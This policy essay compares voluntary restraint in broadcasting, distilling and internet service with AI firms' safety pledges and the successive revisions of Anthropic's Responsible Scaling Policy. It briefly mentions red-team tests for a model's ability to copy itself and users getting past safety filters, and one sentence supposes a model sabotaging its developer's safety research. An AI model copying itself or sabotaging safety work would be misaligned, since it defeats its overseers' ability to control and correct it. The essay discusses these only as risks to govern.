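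The National Association of Broadcasters asked all 536 existing stations to sign a "certificate of promise" to keep to their old wavelengths and hours. Only 150 signed. MacCarthy (1995) points out in *Broadcast Self-Regulation* that the industry knew how to divide up the airwaves but could not persuade stations to accept their share, since some would have had to go out of business. The threat of a new law did not help, because the industry itself wanted one, which Congress passed in February 1927.

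In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt's government gave legal force to a code of fair practice for broadcasters that covered practices such as exaggerated claims and secret advertising discounts. The Supreme Court struck down the system of legally enforced codes in 1935. Broadcasters then adopted a voluntary code, which they largely ignored.

In November 1938 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio stations, warned them that "if you can't police yourself, someone else will do it for you". The following year the broadcasters' trade association adopted a stricter code and set up a committee to enforce it. One rule banned the sale of airtime for controversial opinions, and within about a year it had helped drive Father Coughlin, a notorious radio priest with a national audience, off the air. The threat seems to explain why this code had more effect than the earlier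 one, although the new code was also more specific and had a committee to enforce it.

The television code, which took effect in 1952, lasted much longer. It limited network stations to 9½ minutes of commercials per hour of prime time, according to *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*. A station that broke the rules could lose only its right to display a seal of good practice. Yet most members had kept to the code for 30 years, according to Time's *A door opens to more TV ads*.

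The threat of FCC regulation gave stations a reason to comply with the code. In 1963 the FCC proposed making the code's advertising limits compulsory, and it dropped the proposal only after the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop it. In 1974 it decided against limiting commercials during children's programmes because the code already did so. The code did not always prevent legislation. Cigarette companies supplied a tenth of broadcast advertising revenue in the 1960s, so the association did not restrict their commercials, and Congress banned the commercials.

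Stations also had reason to hold back because scarce airtime could command a higher price. In 1979 the Justice Department sued the association for restricting competition. In March 1982 the court ruled against one of the three sets of advertising rules the government had challenged (Greene, 1982, *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*). The association then accepted a settlement that ended the limits on advertising time as well.

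The three big networks said they planned no immediate change, according to The Press' *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* (1982). A looser FCC guideline of 16 minutes an hour remained until the commission dropped it in 1984. Advertising time then grew gradually, and by the late 2000s a typical hour of prime-time network television contained about 14 minutes of commercials, nearly 50% more than the code had allowed. Competition from cable television may explain some of this increase, but the old limit clearly did not survive as a norm. In 1990 Congress capped commercials during children's programmes at 10½ minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays.

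### Sixty years without liquor on the air

American distillers kept a stricter promise for longer. Their trade association gave up radio advertising in 1936, three years after Prohibition ended, and extended the ban to television in 1948. Brewers and winemakers advertised on both.

The distillers had good reason to be cautious, because temperance groups were still strong and wanted Congress to ban alcohol advertising altogether. A few large companies dominated the business, and none could advertise on television without the others noticing. Much liquor advertising moves drinkers from one brand to another, so a distiller that began advertising would soon have had to spend more just to keep up with its rivals.

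A distiller that broke the industry's own advertising ban would also have had trouble finding a station to run its advertisements. The broadcasters' 1939 code prohibited advertisements for hard liquor, and so did the later television code. But the distillers kept their ban for 14 years after the broadcasters' code ended. The major networks still refused liquor advertisements as a matter of policy, so a distiller that broke the ban could have advertised only on cable channels and local stations.

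By the 1990s Americans had been drinking less liquor for over a decade, and distillers thought beer and wine had an unfair advantage. In June 1996 Seagram advertised its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The month before, the Supreme Court had struck down a Rhode Island ban on advertising liquor prices, which suggested that a federal ban on liquor commercials might not survive a challenge. Seagram had probably planned its campaign by then, but its rivals knew about the ruling when they decided how to respond.

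The trade association dropped the ban that November, five months after Seagram's advertisement. In Granovetter's threshold model, the other distillers would have had low thresholds, meaning that few firms had to abandon the ban before they would too. President Clinton criticised the decision, but in 1997 the FCC's members split evenly on whether to open an inquiry. Liquor commercials still spread slowly, because the major networks went on refusing them for years. NBC agreed to accept them in December 2001 but reversed its decision three months later, under pressure from Congress and health groups.

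### Internet providers after net neutrality

In 2015 the FCC adopted net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from charging websites for faster delivery. Without such rules, a provider could slow a video service that competes with its own. The FCC voted to repeal the 2015 rules in December 2017, and the repeal took effect in June 2018. Comcast, AT&T and Verizon promised not to block or slow lawful traffic.

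These promises had some legal force because providers still had to disclose how they managed traffic, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers. But a company can change a promise before breaking it. In 2017, around the time the FCC's chairman announced his plan to repeal the rules, Comcast removed from its website a statement that it did not create paid fast lanes.

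Customers can't easily tell whether their provider is deliberately slowing a service or the network is busy. David Choffnes of Northeastern University and his colleagues built an app called Wehe to detect deliberate slowing. The app plays back recorded traffic from a service such as Netflix or YouTube, then sends the same data in scrambled form so that the provider can't recognise the service. If the scrambled version repeatedly arrives faster, the provider is probably slowing that service.

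Choffnes and colleagues collected more than a million tests from early 2018 to early 2019. They found that nearly all the major American mobile carriers slowed at least some video services, even at hours when their networks were unlikely to be busy. The practice was much rarer on home connections.

Repeal was not the main cause of video throttling. T-Mobile began reducing the quality of mobile video by default in 2015, while the net neutrality rules were in force, and Choffnes's tests found slowed traffic months before the repeal took effect. Carriers described these limits as part of their data plans. The rules had not stopped the practice that saved carriers the most capacity, and providers seem to have had little interest in the practices people feared most, such as blocking a competitor's website.

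The legal threat never disappeared. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 and has been able to enforce it since 2021. A provider that slowed websites elsewhere would have had to treat Californians differently, and it would have risked provoking a future FCC into regulating again. The FCC restored the federal rules in April 2024, but a federal appeals court put them on hold before they took effect and struck them down in January 2025. That ruling is a poor test of voluntary restraint because it removed rules that providers had not yet had to obey.

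### What the industries had in common

The table compares the industries. Its descriptions of gains and threats are rough judgements.

| | Number of firms | Visibility of breaches | Gain from defecting first | Threat of new law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio stations, 1926 | 536 | High | Very large for some | No deterrent | Failed at once |
| Drug makers, 1993 | Over 20 | High for list prices, low for discounts | Moderate | Strong | List prices coordinated for some months |
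| Chemical makers, 1990s | About 180 | Low | Moderate | Moderate | No faster improvement |
| Television stations, 1952–82 | Hundreds, but three main networks | High | Moderate | Moderate | Mostly held until the antitrust case |
| Distillers, 1936–96 | A few large ones | High | Small, then growing | Strong, then weak | Held for 60 years |
| Internet providers since 2018 | A few large ones | Low without testing | Small at home, larger on mobile | Moderate | Mostly held at home, not on mobile |

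Voluntary restraint held better when breaches were easy to see, but that was not enough when a company's survival was at stake. Radio stations broadcast on one another's wavelengths even though everyone could hear them do it. The distillers' voluntary ban lasted while a company had little to gain by breaking it, and it ended once the distillers' sales had fallen and a legal ban had become less likely. Those two changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more.

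The drug makers' case is the clearest evidence that a threat of regulation can get many companies to join in voluntary restraint, since no other major company followed Merck's pledge until price controls seemed likely. It is poor evidence that restraint ends when the threat does. The distillers fit that prediction better, but they kept their ban through long periods when Congress showed little interest in passing a law.

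An industry most needs audits and penalties when it has many companies and breaches are hidden, but antitrust law may prevent it from imposing them. The Justice Department refused the drug makers' request for permission, and a court case ended the broadcasters' code. AI companies that agree with one another to slow down face a similar risk. The nuclear operators' association did not have to impose penalties alone because it had the help of a government regulator.

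## How far AI companies kept promises that no law enforced

The nuclear operators' association could call on a regulator when a plant ignored it, but AI companies have made most of their safety promises with no regulator to back them up. For almost 15 months, however, the US government required developers of the largest AI models to report on their safety tests. The end of that requirement is the closest the AI industry has come to losing an enforceable limit.

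### The reporting order of 2023

The duty came from the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30 of that year. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set other thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. A company building or planning such a model had to tell the government about

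- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) and how the company guarded them; and
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers.

The owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how much computing power they had.

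A company could meet all these duties and still release a model that had done badly in its tests. Until the government published its own testing guidance, a company didn't have to run tests. It only had to hand over the results of any tests it had chosen to run on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on software and a model's ability to copy itself. The order could therefore restrain developers only indirectly, if they expected officials to react badly to their reports.

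It's also unclear how firmly the government could have enforced the order. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a White House spokesperson said the mandate would be enforceable. But the reporting section contains no penalty of its own, so a dispute would have depended on how a court read the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

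### What companies went on sharing

After the revocation, companies no longer had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights or the location of their large computing clusters. Their reports were never public, so outsiders can't tell whether any company kept sending them.

Companies kept letting government testers use their models, though they had never been obliged to. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the federal standards agency, access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2026 NIST's testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was working voluntarily with both companies and with Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on companies' consent.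 It and its American counterpart jointly tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024, and both kept working with the two companies after the revocation. In 2025, for example, the American testers found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them.

This access goes further than the old order in one respect, because testers can try the model themselves instead of reading the company's results. It also places little burden on the companies, and government specialists help them for free to find flaws that might otherwise embarrass them. The companies would therefore have had reason to continue even if they cared nothing for the old duty.

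The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two gaps in the agreements. They did not provide for publishing the test results, and they did not include every frontier developer (the companies that build the most capable models of their time). A developer that wanted little contact with officials still had to report under the 2023 order, but it can avoid the agreements by not signing them.

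In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary and concentrates on models that could be useful in cyberattacks. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company deciding whether to volunteer may well keep that in mind, just as broadcasters in 1938 were aware that the government granted their licences.

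### Eight promises to the White House

Three months before the 2023 order, the White House had asked companies for promises instead. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments in July 2023. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to

- have their models red-teamed by their own staff and by outsiders;
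- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and can't do, with the results of safety tests;
- do research on risks to society; and
- use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and revoking the executive order did not cancel them.

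Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators, covering security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company got one point for an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

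The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The second group had only two months less to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect the promises were already a better fit for the early signatories' businesses.

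Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average score of 92%. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study also gives this average as 23% in one place, but the individual company scores it reports average 17%. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

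### Promises kept in private

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say so gets no points, and it may have good reason not to, since describing its defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly. Some of the companies that scored zero for protecting weights also do little model development of their own, so they had less to protect.

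The scoring could be generous too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling sound and images, but half of the 16 don't make models that produce either. The eight that do averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps in the right direction even where a company was doing the opposite as well. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average of 53% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of how many promises companies kept.

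The low score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws is harder to excuse than the even lower score for protecting weights. A company has no reason to keep such a reward secret, because it works only if the people who might find flaws know about it. If eight companies published nothing about these rewards for their AI systems, they probably weren't offering them.

Some of the promises were so vague that no one could tell whether a company had broken them. Wang and colleagues ask what would count as a failure to "advance privacy", and doubt that such commitments mean much. By contrast, a senator could check the drug companies' promise to keep price rises below inflation against a list of prices.

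### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, before the next summit in France in February 2025. Some had also signed the White House commitments, but this group was more international and included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China.

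The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 companies when the deadline passed. Ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly met every part of the commitment, and six of the 16 got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Even the better frameworks, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, were vague about how much risk would be too much.

More companies have published frameworks since then, but ten months after the deadline, ten of the original 16 had one for severe risks. Four more companies later joined the 16, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and by August 2025 twelve of the 20 had published a framework. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The ten also exclude IBM, which had only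 summarised how it already managed AI, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Most of the companies without a safety framework are not the ones with the most dangerous models, which makes the gap less alarming. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that the wording of existing frameworks is often too vague to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The study scored twelve frameworks and found a median of about 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

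The Seoul text also allowed companies to rewrite their frameworks as long as they explained the changes publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revision is sensible when nobody knows yet how to measure the risks, but a company can also keep its promise to have a framework while weakening its contents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers accused four leading developers of weakening their pause commitments in this way.

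### Which promises changed what companies did

A company that keeps a promise may just be doing what it already planned to do, like the many House candidates in 1976 who never needed to spend as much as the old ceiling allowed. Several of the AI promises look similar. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do this kind of testing. Every company scored the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues also searched for evidence going back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for things it did before it had promised anything.

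Companies have a weaker record on the promises that required new spending or gave outsiders some power. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with its testing institute. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. One would expect this pattern if the commitments mostly described what the companies already did, though secrecy could explain part of it, at least for insider threats.

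The Seoul deadline is the best evidence that a pledge made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the promise required nothing new of them. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the ten days or so before the deadline, which was probably not a coincidence. xAI produced a draft in time for the summit and a finished version that August. The promise was specific, had a date, was made to two governments and was tracked by a watchdog, and it got companies to write documents they would probably not have written so soon.

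Those documents may not have changed how anyone builds AI. The members of Responsible Care also adopted the codes they had promised to adopt, yet cut pollution no faster than other chemical companies. King and Lenox could show this because the government collected emissions figures from both groups. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, and neither the Midas Project nor Wang and colleagues compared signatories with companies that had promised nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, which would help to show whether the commitment had changed what they did.

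A promise to publish safety results is hardest to keep when a company is hurrying to release a model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and labelled the release experimental. It published its first report on the model's safety about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House to publish such reports for significant new models, but the commitment set no deadline, so it is debatable whether the report was late. Three weeks may not matter much for safety, but Google did not hold the release until the report was ready.

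### Laws that now cover the same ground

Some of what companies promised in 2023 and 2024 is now law in the European Union. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

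California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is closer to the Seoul promise. A developer that trains models with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version resembles California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

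SB 53 turns part of a pledge into an enforceable limit. A company that promises in its framework to run a certain test before each release can now face a penalty for skipping it. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Comcast similarly removed a net neutrality promise from its website instead of breaking it. An ambitious framework now carries more legal risk than a modest one, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

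The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of the lowest revenue that brings a company under the strictest rules, and a far smaller share of what the leading developers earn. The parents in Haifa paid their fines and came late more often. A large developer might likewise treat $1 million as the price of an early release, although it would also face the publicity of a lawsuit by the attorney general.

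These laws make it harder to tell whether voluntary promises work. If OpenAI publishes its framework in 2026, it may be keeping the promise it made in Seoul or obeying California. The largest American developers were free of Biden's order and of the European and Californian duties only from January 20 to early August 2025, a little over six months. During those months they knew when the European duties would begin, and California's legislature was debating SB 53. Because the period was short and the threat of regulation was always present, companies' good behaviour then is weak evidence of how they would behave without that threat.

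### The attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration and much of the AI industry argue that companies can't reasonably follow 50 different sets of state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Without support from Congress, Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

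An executive order can't repeal a state law. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The White House accepted this in March 2026, when it asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that the administration considers too burdensome, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to decide that.

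The pressure has had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado held back because it feared losing a lawsuit, whereas the companies in the previous examples held back because they feared a new law.

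Congress's main proposal began as a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

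The draft was then split into separate bills. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the one on catastrophic risks, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Developers would still have to publish their plans for managing severe risks and report incidents, and independent organisations would check their work.

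In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed. Trump could also veto the rewritten bill. At the start of December 2026, the federal government had been issuing orders, frameworks and proposals for a year but had not passed a statute that overrides a state AI law. The Justice Department still intends to litigate, and in November it announced a new task force that absorbs the one from January, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

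### What would depend on promises alone

If Congress replaced the state laws with something like the FRONTIER Act, developers would face more enforceable duties than they do now, since California doesn't require an independent audit. Restraint would depend much more on companies' promises if courts struck down the state laws, or if Congress overrode them without replacing them. The table shows what limits would then remain for the largest developers.

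| | Required by the EU | Required by California | Required in the US without state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | No general duty to publish | Yes | No |
| Following the framework | Must manage serious risks | Yes, but the company can revise it | No |
| Testing for severe risks | Yes | Must publish how it assesses them | No |
| Protecting model weights | Yes | Must publish its approach | No |
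| Reporting serious incidents to a government | Yes | Yes | No |
| Giving government testers access before release | Only if the Commission demands it | No | No |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | No | No | No |

A developer that sells its models in Europe would still have to test them, protect them and report incidents there. Keeping weaker security for a model's weights outside Europe would be wasteful, so Americans would get some of the benefit. They would lose more on disclosure than on security, because a developer can satisfy the European Commission without telling the public much. A developer could also keep its riskiest models off the European market, or use them only inside the company.

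American consumer protection law would still apply to a company that lied about its safety practices, as it did to internet providers after the repeal of net neutrality. But the law wouldn't stop a company from deleting its safety framework and saying nothing more.

The last two practices in the table already depend on promises, whatever happens to the state laws. Government testers see new American models before release because the developers allow it. The developers have continued to allow it in the nearly two years since Biden's order ended, but during that time testing has been useful to them and has put little burden on them. They have seldom had to choose in public between satisfying the testers and releasing a model ahead of a rival.

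## Pause pledges that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the policy (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until safeguards had brought the risk down to an acceptable level. Anthropic would have to stop if a model was about to become dangerous and the safeguards weren't ready, even if its rivals carried on.

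The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. For example, a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards. These now include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways past the filters, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

### How the exceptions grew

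Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause, a provision that let the company depart from its pledge in stated circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the clause changed. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only when AI could help to prevent it. In version 2, from October 2024, the clause applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it said it would also press the US government to regulate.

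Suppose a rival releases a model that can help people make biological weapons, and users can easily get past its filters. Under the 2023 clause, Anthropic would still have had to hold back its own model until its filters were ready, unless the rival's release threatened an imminent global catastrophe. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could have released its model with weaker filters. Several companies build models of similar ability and protect them differently, so one of them was likely to trigger the broader 2024 clause eventually. But the clause was in a footnote, while the policy's summary still presented the pause as a commitment.

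Anthropic could also change a standard without using the escape clause. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or making a deadline easier to meet.

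Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the language that implied a unilateral pause. Williams and Freund point out that it also reversed the starting point. Under version 2, Anthropic began with strict safeguards for future models and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. Under version 3, Anthropic begins with roughly the safeguards it already has, and promises to delay in order to add stricter ones only if competitors have them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

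### What remains unconditional

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It will extend them to models that could help a well-funded team design new ones. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and about once a year an outside organisation will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

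Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding than its plan for itself. Once AI can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models and have controls that prevent even its chief executive from misusing them. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. Its plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and an external review of its Risk Reports.

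Anthropic can revise even the unconditional promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy if its board approves, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Williams and Freund think it's unclear whether the company would pause if it found it couldn't keep those promises. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with California's SB 53, so the state probably couldn't fine it for breaking a promise that appears only in the policy.

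### Three promises about competitors, and a gap

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The last row of the table is the case the appendix leaves open.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer has a significant lead |
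| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one has weak safeguards | Nothing specific | No |

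Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from automating AI research. One rival has excellent safeguards and the other almost none. Anthropic has no clear lead, so it doesn't have to delay for that reason. It also can't say that all its competitors are careful, so it doesn't have to match the careful one before going ahead. It might have to try to copy a cheap safeguard from the careful rival, but it could keep building and releasing models in the meantime.

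A close race is very likely to look like this, and it is also when a company would give up the most by keeping a promise to hold back. The 2023 policy would have required a pause here unless the careless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic now says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, wording that reflects an April 2026 clarification. If it went ahead mainly because rivals posed similar risks anyway, the Risk Report would have to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors. The report would also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors. These requirements make it harder to go ahead casually, but they don't otherwise make it harder to go ahead.

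The two promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models, and Anthropic's threshold for these is very high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. For example, if models' effective scale had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in one year, the equivalent of two years' growth at the earlier rate.

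In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the speed test wouldn't count AI tools that merely kept progress from slowing. If researchers were running out of ideas and AI made up the difference, progress would continue at its old speed and the company wouldn't consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic drew the line there because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. But a developer could depend heavily on AI for its research without being bound by either promise to delay.

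### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Anthropic mainly argues that AI safety is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said in both February and July that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

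A pause by a careful developer could increase the overall risk of a catastrophe. Suppose three developers are equally likely to be the first to build an extremely powerful model, and only the first one matters. The careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other two have a 30% chance each, so the overall risk is about 22%. If the careful developer pauses, it lowers its own risk to 1%, but its chance of being first falls to 10%. The overall risk then rises to about 27%.

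That assumes the others behave the same way whether or not the careful developer races. If competing with it makes them rush, their risk might be 40% while it races and 30% once it pauses. The overall risk would then be about 28% if it races, slightly more than the 27% if it pauses.

How much a pause helps also depends on the type of danger. If a terrorist can already get help from a careless company's model, another model with weak filters may add little risk. But a model that sabotages its own developer's safety research is an additional danger, however careless other companies are. In that case, a developer that pauses removes one source of risk, but it has to weigh that benefit against any influence it loses by pausing.

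In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes his strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and pushes rivals to copy them. He thinks Anthropic can do this best as the leading company, but admits that by being ahead it speeds up the whole field. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

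The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals then copy both the responsible practices and the speed. He considers this a bad bargain because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company must lead to have influence, though it leaves open how much influence a company would keep if it fell far behind.

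Another argument for the change is that it lets the company be more honest about danger. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Test results are often ambiguous, so a company that would lose months by reading them pessimistically has a reason to read them optimistically. The change weakens that incentive by making the consequences of a declaration less severe.

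The new policy still leaves Anthropic some temptation to avoid declaring a model highly capable. If Anthropic had a clear lead, that declaration could still force it to delay, and Anthropic itself decides whether the model qualifies. The policy removes much more of the temptation in a close race with a careless rival, because the declaration no longer requires a delay in that case.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also argued that some of the strictest security standards were not yet achievable and that sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Williams and Freund think the company had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its model added little danger even when it added a lot.

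I would be reasonable to ask why Anthropic couldn't have kept a narrower promise.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither measure would have put it far behind its competitors.

### Lost trust and self-grading

People disagreed about how firm the old promise had been. Many had understood it as binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but thought that such a new kind of policy was always likely to need drastic changes. His critics replied that they had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the pause meant to make it adopt them.

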